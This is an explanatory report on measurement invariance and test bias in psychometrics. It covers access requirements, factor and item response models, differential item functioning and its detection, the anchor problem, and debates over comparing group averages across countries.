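# Measurement invariance and test bias: comparing groups when one of them cannot take the test

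## What a test score is meant to show, and three things called bias

Measurement invariance is a condition a test must meet before its scores can be used to compare two groups. Roughly, people with the same level of the ability being tested must have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. The idea is part of psychometrics, the study of how to build psychological and educational tests and interpret their results. Critics suspected even the early intelligence tests of bias against people from other cultures and speakers of other languages. One response was the "culture-free" test, which uses geometric figures instead of words. From the late 1970s, the discussion shifted towards statistical models of how a test, or a single question in it, works in different groups.

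Those models require answers, and some test-takers cannot give any. A blind pupil cannot read a printed test, and a person who does not know the test's language can answer little or none of it. A similar problem arises when researchers set one task for several animal species, or compare people with AI systems. In such cases, a low score may have little to do with the ability the researchers wanted to measure.

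### Scores and latent traits

A test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks that the examiner presents and scores in a fixed way. A construct is the "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure", such as deductive reasoning, eighth-grade mathematics or depression. The handbook chapter *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) takes this definition from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish together. A person's level on the construct is that person's latent trait. The score is a number that the examiner computes from the answers, often by counting the correct ones.

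"Latent" means that nobody can observe the trait directly. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, illustrates the difficulty with an instrument that estimates the perimeters of circles well but overestimates those of rectangles. Its user could discover the fault by comparing the estimates for a circle and a rectangle whose true perimeters are equal, because there are very accurate ways to measure length. Psychology has no such gold standard for mathematical proficiency or depression. Researchers have only answers, which are unreliable. A pupil who knows how to subtract sometimes slips, for example, and one who doesn't sometimes guesses right.

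The score is therefore evidence about the trait, and it can be good or bad evidence. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), rejects strict operationism, the view that a construct is simply whatever the test measures. A score is one of many possible indicators of the construct, and it depends on the person and the setting as well as on the items. For this reason Messick treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. On his account, the same 12 out of 20 could support a conclusion about one person's arithmetic but not about another's. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, disagree. On their simpler account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On either account, a researcher cannot read the trait directly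 from the score.

### What a test measures and what it presupposes

Suppose a market trader who never learned to read takes a written arithmetic test with twenty word problems. In one of them, she has to add the number of loaves a baker sold in the morning to the number he sold in the afternoon. She adds prices in her head all day and rarely makes a mistake, but she can't read any of the problems, so she hands in an empty sheet and scores zero.

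Arithmetic is the target ability here, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. Reading is an access requirement, meaning something a test-taker needs in order to take the test but that is not part of the target ability. The test also has access requirements that are easier to overlook, such as seeing the page, holding a pencil and knowing that the answer goes in the box. Rodriguez and Thurlow make much the same distinction between "target skills" and "access skills", and remark that people often take access skills for granted. The barriers they list may be physical, perceptual, emotional or cognitive, or may come from the test-taker's social, cultural or linguistic background. They place the fault mainly in the design of the test, since a barrier appears only when a feature of the test interacts with a feature of the person.

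Most barriers are partial. A slow reader gets through half of the problems and misunderstands two. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. He gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading, on which poor readers and people with limited English score lower than their knowledge warrants. Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* makes the same point about the language of mathematics tests. The market trader is the extreme case, in which the difficulty determines the whole score. Scores can also be too high. A pupil who already knows a passage will do well on questions about it, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness.

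Whether a skill is an access requirement or part of the target ability depends on how the test's makers define the construct. Reading is an access requirement in an arithmetic test and the target ability in a reading test. People can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line. Messick suggests that the ability to explain a mathematical idea might well count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", which included it. The purpose of testing matters as well. If an employer wants to predict success in a job that requires both reading and technical knowledge, a reading-heavy test of technical knowledge may work quite well, even though its scores remain a poor guide to the knowledge alone.

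Rodriguez and Thurlow raise the prior question of who decides what the target is. They give the example of wild rice cultivation, a centuries-old practice in American Indian communities in Minnesota that draws on science, mathematics and agriculture. A pupil might show real knowledge of these subjects in that setting but much less in the settings test-writers usually choose. The test's makers have to decide whether familiarity with the usual settings is part of the target ability, and they may do so without noticing.

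Competence is what a system (a person, animal or machine) can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does in a given test. The trader is highly competent in arithmetic, but her performance on the written test is nil. Performance can fall short of competence for reasons such as fatigue, a misread instruction or an unmet access requirement. It can also exceed competence, through a lucky guess or a clue that gives the answer away.

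Once an examiner has ruled out luck and stray clues, a high score is fairly strong evidence of competence, because it is hard to see how else the test-taker could have produced it, but a low score is weak evidence of incompetence until the examiner knows that the test-taker met the access requirements. A claim about competence is also vague until someone states which conditions count as "suitable". Reading the problems aloud to the trader seems a fair way to find out how well she adds, but handing her a calculator does not, because the calculator would do the adding.

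### Three meanings of "test bias"

People who call a test biased may have any of three complaints in mind:

- An average gap: members of one group score lower on average than members of the other.
- Unequal measurement: people with the same latent trait tend to get different scores depending on their group.
- Unequal prediction: the same score goes with different later outcomes, such as college grades, in the two groups.

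The complaint about averages is the most common in public debate, but a difference in averages does not establish either of the other two kinds of bias. In 2019 a letter to the Regents of the University of California asked them to stop using admissions test scores, and treated the large differences between racial and ethnic groups as a sign of bias. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the bodies behind the *Standards*, answered with a short statement, *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), which compares the complaint to blaming a thermometer for global warming. If two groups have had unequal schooling, a sound test of what they have learned will show a difference.

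In an invented example, two schools each have 100 pupils, all fluent readers, who take the same twenty-item arithmetic test. In both schools, pupils who are strong in arithmetic average 16 points and weak pupils average 8. North School has 75 strong pupils and 25 weak ones, so its average is 14. South School has the opposite mix and averages 10. The schools' averages differ by four points, but pupils of the same ability average the same score in both, so the test measures arithmetic the same way in each school. Wells uses the term "impact" for a difference like this, where the groups really do differ on the latent trait.

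Suppose instead that South School has the 75 strong pupils and North School the 25, and that the southern pupils have to read the problems in a second language, which lowers each of their scores by four points. The southern average falls from 14 to 10, the same as the northern average. The gap has vanished, but every southern pupil now scores four points lower than a northern pupil of equal ability. An average gap, or the lack of one, therefore does not show whether a test measures both groups equally. To find out, a researcher has to compare people who match on the trait, which is difficult because nobody can observe the trait.

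The thermometer comparison is right if the thermometer works, but whether a given admissions test works is a separate question. NCME's statement attributes the score gaps to unequal educational opportunity but presents no evidence that the tests measure the groups equally well. According to the more cautious passage it quotes from the 2014 *Standards*, group differences do not by themselves make a test biased, but they should prompt "heightened scrutiny" for possible bias. In lecture slides on psychological measurement, Newsom (2025) defines bias as implying that two groups' scores differ although their values on the construct should be the same.

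A test may also measure all groups in the same way and still be the wrong one to use. Rodriguez and Thurlow describe a reading test that would select 80 to 90 percent of the students of color in a large population for remedial teaching, but only 10 percent of the White students. In their view, that result would justify dropping the test, whatever its technical quality. This judgment is about the test's effects on people, so it can hold even if every score is accurate. Messick similarly treats harm from accurate scores as a problem of social policy, and harm from irrelevant difficulty as a problem of measurement.

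Unequal prediction is different because it involves something outside the test. Suppose that students from poorer families more often have to work night shifts at college. Two students with equal ability and equal test scores may then get different grades, and a forecast of grades that is accurate for one group will be inaccurate for the other, even though the test measured both students in the same way. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, report that psychologists long confused equal prediction with equal measurement. When groups differ on the trait being measured, a test can seldom have both.

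### Four reasons for a zero

In the simplest scheme, an item is scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Some data files leave a blank where there was no answer, and others turn blanks into zeros. Either way, test-takers in very different situations can end up with the same entry.

| What happened | Example | Evidence about the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed | A pupil reads the problem, works on it and writes a wrong answer | Some evidence of a low level |
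| Could not try | The market trader cannot read the problem | None; the entry reflects her reading |
| Did not get the test | A pupil was at home with a fever | None from the entry itself |
| The attribute has no meaning for this test-taker | A questionnaire about satisfaction with one's marriage reaches someone who has never married | There is no level to find |

These cases differ in what would change the result. The feverish pupil would score normally if tested a week later. The trader would hand in an empty sheet again, but she would answer the problems if someone read them aloud. Reading aloud would not help the pupil who understood the problem but could not do the sum. No version of the marriage questionnaire could measure marital satisfaction in an unmarried person.

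Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's account of validity helps to distinguish the unmarried person's case from the trader's. The account concerns tests, but one can apply its two requirements, that the attribute exists and that it causally affects the score, to a single test-taker. The unmarried person's case fails the first requirement because the attribute does not exist for that person. The trader does have some level of arithmetic ability, but her case fails the second requirement because her sheet would be empty whether she was poor or brilliant at calculating.

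The entries in a real file are often harder to sort than the table suggests. If the arithmetic test were multiple choice with four options per item, the trader could tick boxes at random and get about five of the twenty right. Her paper would then have no blanks, and her result would look like that of a weak pupil who had tried. Absence can also be informative, for instance if pupils who expect to fail stay at home. An animal's failure to respond is harder to interpret than the trader's empty page, because the examiner can't ask the animal the reason.

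Rodriguez and Thurlow recount that for some students with disabilities, changes such as braille or extra time were not enough to give them access to the general tests. In 1997, US federal law therefore required states to develop alternate assessments by 2000 for students who could not take the general tests even with such changes.

From here on, this report deals with people who could not attempt the test and their effect on comparisons between groups, which can be large. Suppose two villages each have 100 adults, whose arithmetic ability would earn them an average of 12 points in each village. Everyone in the first village can read, but 40 people in the second cannot, so they cannot take the test. The readers in the second village also average 12. If the analyst scores the other 40 as zeros, the second village's average drops to 7.2 and its people appear to be much worse at arithmetic. If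 the analyst leaves the 40 out, the average is 12, which is correct only because readers and non-readers in this village happen to be equally good at arithmetic. The analyst could not have learned that from the test results.

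## Measurement invariance: definition, levels and detection

When people in both groups can at least attempt a test, psychometrics has an exact definition of measuring them in the same way. Gideon Mellenbergh, a Dutch psychometrician, proposed it in 1989, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out much of what follows from it. With X for the score, ξ for the latent trait and g for the group, it reads:

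F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), for all values of X, ξ and g

F is the distribution of scores, or how likely each score is, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, among people with the same level of the trait, any particular score is as likely in one group as in another. If 30 percent of the North School pupils at one exact level of arithmetic ability would score 12 or less, then 30 percent of the South School pupils at that level must too, and the same must hold for every other score and level of ability. X can be the answer to one item, the total, or a whole set of subtest scores.

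Meredith proves that the definition is equivalent to score and group being independent once the trait is fixed. If you already knew a pupil's arithmetic ability, learning which school she went to would not help you predict her score.

Invariance requires people of equal ability to have the same spread of scores in each group, as well as the same average. Suppose that pupils of a certain ability average 12 points in both schools, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 in the north and 3 in the south, perhaps because southern pupils take the test in a noisy hall. If everyone with 15 points or more wins a prize, and the scores follow a normal curve, about 2 percent of these northern pupils will win it and about 16 percent of the southern ones. Meredith objects to unequal spread because it would give people with the same qualifications different chances of selection. He also points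 out that invariance always relates to a particular grouping. A test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant when the analyst splits each sex by age.

### Four levels of invariance

Checking whether a test meets the definition requires a model of how the trait produces scores. For scores that take many values, such as subtest totals or ratings, the usual choice is the factor model:

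X = τ + λξ + ε

This is an ordinary regression line with an unobserved predictor. The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose trait is zero. The loading λ is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The residual ε covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this item or subtest requires. Each item has its own τ, λ and residual variance, and any of the three can differ between groups. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

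| Level | What must be equal in the groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | No quantities yet |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings λ as well | How the trait varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts τ as well | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | Averages and spreads of the observed scores, as reflections of the trait alone |

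In their review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) treat scalar invariance as sufficient for comparing average traits. In *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) use the term "measurement invariance" only when all four levels hold. Their usage is closer to Mellenbergh's definition, which concerns the whole distribution. The next section covers the dispute over how much invariance a given purpose needs.

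If a test has metric but not scalar invariance, two groups with the same average trait can have different average scores. Suppose a test consists of five exercises, each marked out of ten, with a loading of 1 and an intercept of 6. In group B alone, the fifth exercise has an intercept of 5.5, because its instructions contain a word that many people in B don't know. If both groups have an average trait of zero, group A averages 30 points in total and group B 29.5. Since one unit of the trait is worth five points, an analyst who trusted the totals would wrongly conclude that B's average trait is 0.1 units lower.

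Everyone in group B loses half a point, whatever their ability. Subtracting a constant from every score in a group doesn't change the group's variances or covariances, so the loadings are equal across groups and the test passes as metrically invariant. An analysis of covariances alone cannot detect this fault, so Meredith insists that the model also include the means.

### Item response curves and differential item functioning

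Many items have only two outcomes, right and wrong, and a straight line suits them badly because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead. The item response curve gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of the trait, which this branch of the field usually writes as θ. In the two-parameter logistic model, the curve is:

P(X = 1 | θ) = exp[a(θ − b)] / (1 + exp[a(θ − b)])

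The difficulty b is the level of θ at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly, and the slope a measures how sharply the item separates people just above that level from those just below it. For such an item, measurement invariance means the groups have the same curve. If their curves differ, the item has differential item functioning (DIF).

Suppose an item has a slope of 1 in both groups, but a difficulty of 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A person in group A with θ = 0 has a probability of 0.50 of answering correctly. A person in group B with the same θ has a probability of exp(−0.5) / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.38. The last column of the table below shows a different fault, in which the difficulty is 0 in both groups but the slope in group B is 0.5.

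| Trait level θ | Group A | Group B, item harder | Group B, slope flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The harder item puts group B at a disadvantage at every level. The gap in probability varies, but the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) are always about 1.65 times as high in A as in B, which is uniform DIF. With the flatter slope, the item favours A among able people and B among weak ones, which is non-uniform DIF. The distinction goes back to *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias* (Mellenbergh, 1982). Similarly, in the factor model, unequal intercepts produce uniform bias and unequal loadings produce non-uniform bias.

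### Where the difference comes from

An item has no way of detecting which group a person belongs to. If two people with the same θ have different chances of answering it, something else about them must differ. The standard account is that the answer also depends on a second ability, η, which the test's makers did not intend to measure, and that the groups differ in η at equal θ. The curve for group g is then an average over the values of η found in that group:

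P_g(X = 1 | θ) = ∫ P(X = 1 | θ, η) f_g(η | θ) dη

The first factor under the integral is the probability for a person with a given combination of the two abilities, and it is the same in all groups. The second, f_g(η | θ), describes how common each value of η is among members of group g with trait level θ.

If η takes only two values, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. Suppose η indicates whether a pupil reads fluently, and that at a certain level of arithmetic a fluent reader solves a word problem with probability 0.8 and a poor reader with probability 0.3. At that level, 90 percent of the pupils in group A and 50 percent of those in group B read fluently. Group A's curve at that level is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and group B's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. An unmet access requirement, such as reading in an arithmetic test, thus shows up as DIF, at least when some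 members of each group meet it. A group with no access at all is a separate problem, discussed in a later section.

DIF depends on the difference in η at equal θ, not on the overall difference. Suppose reading and arithmetic are related in the same way in both groups, and group B reads worse on average only because fewer of its pupils are good at arithmetic. The two averages over η would then be equal at every θ, and the item would have no DIF.

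Meredith gives much the same account, starting from factor analysis. If an analyst fits a one-factor model to a test that has a dominant factor and some minor ones, group differences in the minor factors will look like item bias. But a second ability is only one possible cause of item bias. In *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, Borsboom discusses the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning in which patients have to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version uses a literal translation, which is much easier to pronounce. The item may therefore measure the same single attribute in both languages and still be easier in Spanish.

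*Different Kinds of DIF*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, describes a hypothetical questionnaire that measures height and includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet pictures a women's team and says yes, while a man of the same height pictures a men's team and says no. The item has DIF because men and women of equal height answer it differently, but the difference arises because respondents compare themselves with their own sex, and no second ability is involved. The item is useless for comparing men with women, but it is quite a good guide to height within each sex, so deleting it may lose useful information.

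### Testing the levels one after another

For scores that fit the factor model, the usual method of detection is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits the model to both groups at once and adds constraints in steps:

1. Require the same pattern of items and factors in each group, but let all the numbers differ. If this model fits badly, the analysis stops here.
2. Require equal loadings, and see how much worse the model fits.
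3. Require equal intercepts too, while letting the groups' average traits differ.
4. Require equal residual variances too.

"Fit" means how closely the averages, variances and covariances implied by the model match those in the data. A constraint can only make the fit worse, so researchers check at each step whether it does so by more than chance would explain. The traditional method is a chi-square test of the difference between two successive models. As Wu and colleagues explain, its result grows with the number of people, so in a large sample the test rejects constraints that are wrong by a trivial amount. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 1 is the best value, and accept a constraint if the index drops by no more than about 0.01. Passing a step does not prove equality, since the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

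The third step checks whether the gap between the groups' mean scores on each subtest is proportional to the subtest's loading, as it should be if the groups differ only in the trait. With loadings of 1, 1 and 0.5 and a trait difference of 2 units, the gaps should be 2, 2 and 1 points. If the third gap is 3 points, the trait accounts for only 1 of them, and the other 2 must be attributed to a difference in intercepts.

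In 2004, Te Nijenhuis and colleagues examined how well the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, worked for children of immigrants. They found equal loadings and only small DIF effects and concluded that there was little bias, but they had not tested the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, reanalysed the scores of 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority and 131 of Moroccan or Turkish descent. Requiring equal loadings did not significantly worsen the model's fit, but requiring equal intercepts clearly did.

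The largest discrepancy was in Verbal Meaning, a vocabulary subtest on which the groups differed by 2.26 standard deviations. The underlying factor could explain that difference only if the subtest's loading were about twice those of the other two subtests on the same factor, but its loading was the smallest of the three. The second subtest with a lower intercept for the minority children asked them to learn names, several of them from Dutch fairy tales, and the third was storytelling. Together, the three lowered the minority children's total by 13.8 points, or about 7 IQ points by the test manual's conversion. The Dutch education ministry used IQ cut-offs such as 70 or 85 in assigning children to special education, so an error of that size could change whether a child was placed there.

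Te Nijenhuis and colleagues' omission was common. Wicherts reviewed 110 studies of invariance published in psychology journals in 2005, and only 27 of them tested the intercepts. Groups can still be compared when some intercepts are unequal, if enough subtests remain invariant. The analyst lets the faulty intercepts differ and estimates the groups' average traits from the other subtests. Wicherts and Dolan obtained their 7 points this way, assuming that the other nine subtests were fair.

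### Matching people on their total score

For items marked right or wrong, a much simpler procedure needs no factor model. Mantel and Haenszel devised it in 1959 for medical studies, and Holland and Thayer (1986) discussed its use for test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. The analyst sorts people into bands by total score, which stands in for the trait, compares the two groups on the item within each band, and pools the comparisons.

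In this invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B have answered the item under study.

| Total score | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong | People in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Middle | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| High | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Overall, 68 percent of A and 45 percent of B got the item right, a gap of 23 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because A has more high scorers. Within the bands the gaps are smaller: 40 against 25 percent, 67 against 50, and 80 against 67.

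To pool the bands, the analyst multiplies A's right answers by B's wrong answers in each band, divides by the number of people in the band, and adds up the results. That gives 8 × 30 / 60 + 20 × 15 / 60 + 40 × 10 / 80 = 14. The same calculation with A's wrong answers and B's right answers gives 12 × 10 / 60 + 10 × 15 / 60 + 10 × 20 / 80 = 7. The ratio of the two sums, α, is 2, so among people with similar totals, the odds of a correct answer are twice as high in A as in B. Without DIF, α should be close to 1.

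*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) reports that the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, used this procedure to detect DIF and a second one, standardization, to describe it. Standardization compares B's members with A's members in the same bands, and weights each band by the number of B's members in it. By this measure, B's members did 15 percentage points worse. The remaining 8 points of the raw gap come from the groups' different mixes of low and high scorers, which is impact and not DIF.

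Testers usually multiply the natural logarithm of α by −2.35, which puts it on a scale where zero means no DIF. In the example, this gives −1.63. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) sets out the conventional cut-offs, which ignore the sign. DIF is negligible (class A) if the value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, large (class C) if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate (class B) otherwise. With only 200 people, the standard error is about 0.74, so the item falls into class B. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, it would fall into class C.

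The method has two weaknesses. It pools the bands into one ratio, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. If group A does better among high scorers and group B among low scorers, the differences may cancel. It also matches people on an observed total rather than on the trait. Holland and Thayer showed that under the Rasch model, in which all items have the same slope, equal curves still imply that α is 1, as long as the total includes the item under study. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, found that this result does not hold for items in general.

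### The anchor problem

Both methods test an item by comparing it with other items. The analyst first needs anchor items, which work the same way in both groups, to place the groups on one scale before testing the rest. The nine other subtests served as the anchor in the RAKIT study, and the total score serves as the anchor in the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. But testing whether the anchors themselves are fair would require other anchors.

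A larger sample does not help. Suppose five items follow the Rasch model with a slope of 1, and the data show the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 0.8 lower in group B on items 1 to 4 and 1.3 lower on item 5. At least three explanations fit these data equally well.

| Assumption | B's average trait, relative to A | Extra difficulty for B, items 1–4 | Extra difficulty for B, item 5 |
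|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–4 are fair | 0.8 lower | 0 | 0.5 |
| Item 5 is fair | 1.3 lower | −0.5 | 0 |
| The groups are equal in the trait | Equal | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On the first assumption, one item is too hard for B. On the second, four items are too easy for B. On the third, all five are too hard for B and the groups do not differ in arithmetic. Each pattern of answers has the same probability under all three assumptions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows more generally that adding any constant c to one group's average trait and subtracting c times each item's slope from that item's DIF effect gives an equivalent model. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (November 2026) makes the same point with five Rasch items and a shift of 0.8.

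The data do determine how the items compare with each other. In all three rows, item 5 is 0.5 harder for B than items 1 to 4. According to the review, Bechger and Maris built a method on this fact in 2015, which tests pairs of items without identifying which item in a pair is faulty. To identify the faulty item, the analyst needs at least one item known to be fair, since fixing its DIF at zero leaves only one possible value for c. According to *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023), this works even when the analyst does not know which group each person belongs to.

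These methods therefore cannot detect a bias that all items share. If the second language makes every problem harder by the same amount for the pupils of South School, no item stands out, and the whole loss appears as lower ability in arithmetic. Matching on total score doesn't help, because a southern pupil with 12 points is then better at arithmetic than the northern pupil with 12 points she is matched with. Some newer methods, such as the alignment method that Leitgöb and colleagues describe, don't require the analyst to name anchor items but assume that most items are invariant. This assumption is reasonable if only a few items contain an unfamiliar word. It is a poor one when the whole test is in the wrong language or format. The evidence must then come from outside the test, for instance from reading the problems aloud to some pupils in their first language.

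### When DIF is not bias

Different methods can flag different items in the same data. Borsboom compared five analyses of the English and Spanish versions of the Mini-Mental State Examination, all based on the same patients. The analyses gave the same result for only 9 of the 21 items. Five of these were free of DIF, such as the ones asking for the year and the day of the week. The other four had DIF. Naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers, and repeating the phrase was easier for Spanish speakers. Borsboom attributes the disagreement over the other twelve items mainly to the cut-offs, since DIF is a matter of degree and almost any item will show a little of it with enough people.

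The item biases ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the total score. Deleting the four items that all the analyses flagged could therefore have made the total more biased. This cancellation protects the comparison of averages, but individual patients can still be misdiagnosed.

A more basic question is whether the test is meant to measure the second ability behind the DIF. In studies of an adult intelligence test in Spain and the Netherlands, which Wicherts and Dolan cite, men scored higher on a general-knowledge subtest than their level on the broader verbal factor would predict. The same statistical result is bias in favour of men if the aim is to measure the verbal factor, but may be a real difference in the target ability if the aim is to measure general knowledge.

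Maeda and Lu encountered this problem with 42,180 items written for state tests of English and mathematics, which pupils in grades 3 to 11 in 20 US states and territories had tried out between 2013 and 2023. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its wording, separately for eight pairs of groups, and used a second technique to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. On items not used in training, the model accounted for 32 percent of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4 percent between Native American and White pupils, for whom there were far fewer items and pupils. The test's makers had already written the items to avoid bias, and only about 6 percent reached the threshold for intermediate DIF between the sexes. The model's input also left out the reading passages and pictures, so wording may matter more than these figures suggest.

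Many of the influential words were terms from the subjects tested. "Summarize", "narrator" and "evidence" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "rounded", "growth" and "nearest" with items that favoured boys. "Multiplication", "equation" and "fraction" were associated with items that favoured Black pupils over White pupils with the same overall ability estimate. Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF reflects smaller areas of content that the tests cover on purpose. Girls may write better than boys with the same English score, in which case the boys must do better on the rest of the test. Since writing items are in the minority, they are the ones that show DIF. This would help explain why panels that review flagged items so often find nothing wrong with them.

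The η in the formula for the second ability would then be part of what the test is meant to measure. Deleting every such item would narrow the test, and it may be right to leave a writing item alone. Other words, such as the names John, Karen and Aaron, are harder to defend as content. These names tended to appear in items that favoured White pupils, and they are not part of any mathematics syllabus. But Maeda and Lu's results are correlations, and some of the listed words, such as "a" and "is", look like noise. A name may be common in a type of problem that some pupils find harder for other reasons. Changing the names and retesting the items would show whether the DIF goes away.

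## What invariance is needed for: comparing averages, predicting outcomes and selecting people

A test may be good enough for one use and not for another. A researcher comparing countries needs their average levels of a trait, a college needs a forecast of grades, and an employer needs to tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Measurement invariance matters for each of these uses, but it guarantees less than people often assume. Some critics doubt that comparing averages requires it.

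### Comparing averages

Most methodologists hold that researchers may compare groups' average traits only if a test has scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts across groups. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) quotes a strong version of this view from Leitgöb and colleagues, who write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

Scalar invariance is hard to achieve with many groups. Kuha and Moustaki (2015), in *Non-equivalence of measurement in latent variable modeling of multigroup data*, analysed answers to six questions about depression from 54,673 people in 29 European countries in 2012. The questions asked how often in the past week people had had experiences such as feeling sad, sleeping restlessly or being unable to get going. Letting any one of the six questions work differently across countries improved the model's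 fit. Even for Sweden, Norway and Denmark alone, they chose a model in which three of the six worked differently across countries.

The usual compromise is partial invariance, in which researchers set the faulty items aside and compare the groups on the rest, as Wicherts and Dolan did with the RAKIT. Approximate invariance is looser and allows each loading and intercept to differ a little from group to group. The best-known method of this kind is alignment. According to Bratt, its developers first suggested that most comparisons would still be valid with up to 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts non-invariant, and later allowed more.

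These choices can change the results. When Kuha and Moustaki assumed that all six questions worked alike everywhere, Germany, the UK and France had similar average levels of depression. When they allowed some questions to work differently across countries, the three averages were far apart. The data favoured allowing this for a fifth question too, which would have left only one to link the countries. The model would fit equally well whichever of the six questions was the link, but each choice gave different averages, which is the anchor problem again. In calculations with artificial data, they also found that even moderate non-equivalence could substantially distort a comparison if the analyst ignored it.

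In an invented example, people in two countries rate their trust in parliament, the courts, the civil service, politicians and the police from 0 to 10. The average in country B is 0.4 points higher than in country A for every institution except the police, for which it is 0.6 points lower. All the loadings are 1. A researcher who relies on partial invariance keeps the four items that agree, sets the police item aside and concludes that trust is 0.4 points higher in B, while one who averages all five items finds a difference of only 0.2 points.

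Which answer is right depends on what "trust" means. If it is a general disposition that causes people's answers, then something else, such as a police scandal, has lowered the police ratings in B, and 0.4 is the better estimate. If it is how much people trust these five institutions on average, distrust of the police is part of the result and 0.2 is correct by definition. Psychometricians call a measurement model reflective if the trait causes the answers, and formative if the answers make up the construct. Bratt's example of a formative measure is alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up units of beer and wine even if people who drink a lot of one don't drink much of the other.

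### The case for comparing anyway

Bratt counts Robitzsch and Lüdtke among the sharpest critics of the idea that invariance is a prerequisite. One argument on the critics' side is that an average can be useful even when it combines unequal effects. Scalar invariance requires the same gap on every item, after allowing for the loadings, but medical researchers can report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. The 0.2 in the trust example is likewise an average of five unequal gaps. Invariance would ensure that any selection of the items gave the same gap, but a researcher who always uses all five does not need this.

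One problem with partial invariance is that different pairs of countries can end up being compared on different items. If the police item is faulty in country B and the courts item in country C, A and B are compared on one set of four items, and A and C on another. The method also assumes that most items are fine. The deviations might instead be numerous, small and equally common in both directions, in which case averaging over all the items would be reasonable. Five or six items are too few to show which pattern is correct.

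The political scientist Christian Welzel, with Ronald Inglehart, had defended an index of "self-expression values" that failed tests of invariance across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports that he and a colleague found so much non-invariance in the index that their models did not converge. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, replied that such tests assess only "internal coherence", or how the items relate to each other. He thinks it matters more that an index is strongly related to other variables, as theory predicts.

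Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added that much non-invariance arises mathematically, because a country's answers vary less when its average is near the end of the scale. If 50 percent of a country's people agree with a statement, the variance of their yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95 percent agree, it is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Items that hardly vary cannot covary much either. The estimated loadings can therefore differ between a country in the middle of the scale and one near its end, even if everyone understands the statements the same way.

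In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answer that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. On an item response curve with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a rise in the trait from 0 to 1 increases the probability of agreeing from 0.50 to 0.73, but a rise from 3 to 4 increases it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Straight lines fitted in two countries at these levels would have very different slopes, although both countries share one curve. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to distrust a linear model near the end of a scale, but a weaker reason to give up testing for invariance.

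Meuleman and colleagues also object that correlations with other variables can validate an index across countries only if the index is already comparable. If every score in one country is off by the same amount, the correlations within that country do not change, so they cannot be used to detect the error. An error may even strengthen correlations between countries. For instance, if people in richer countries are more reluctant to give an interviewer an illiberal answer, an index of liberal values will rise with national income even if the values do not.

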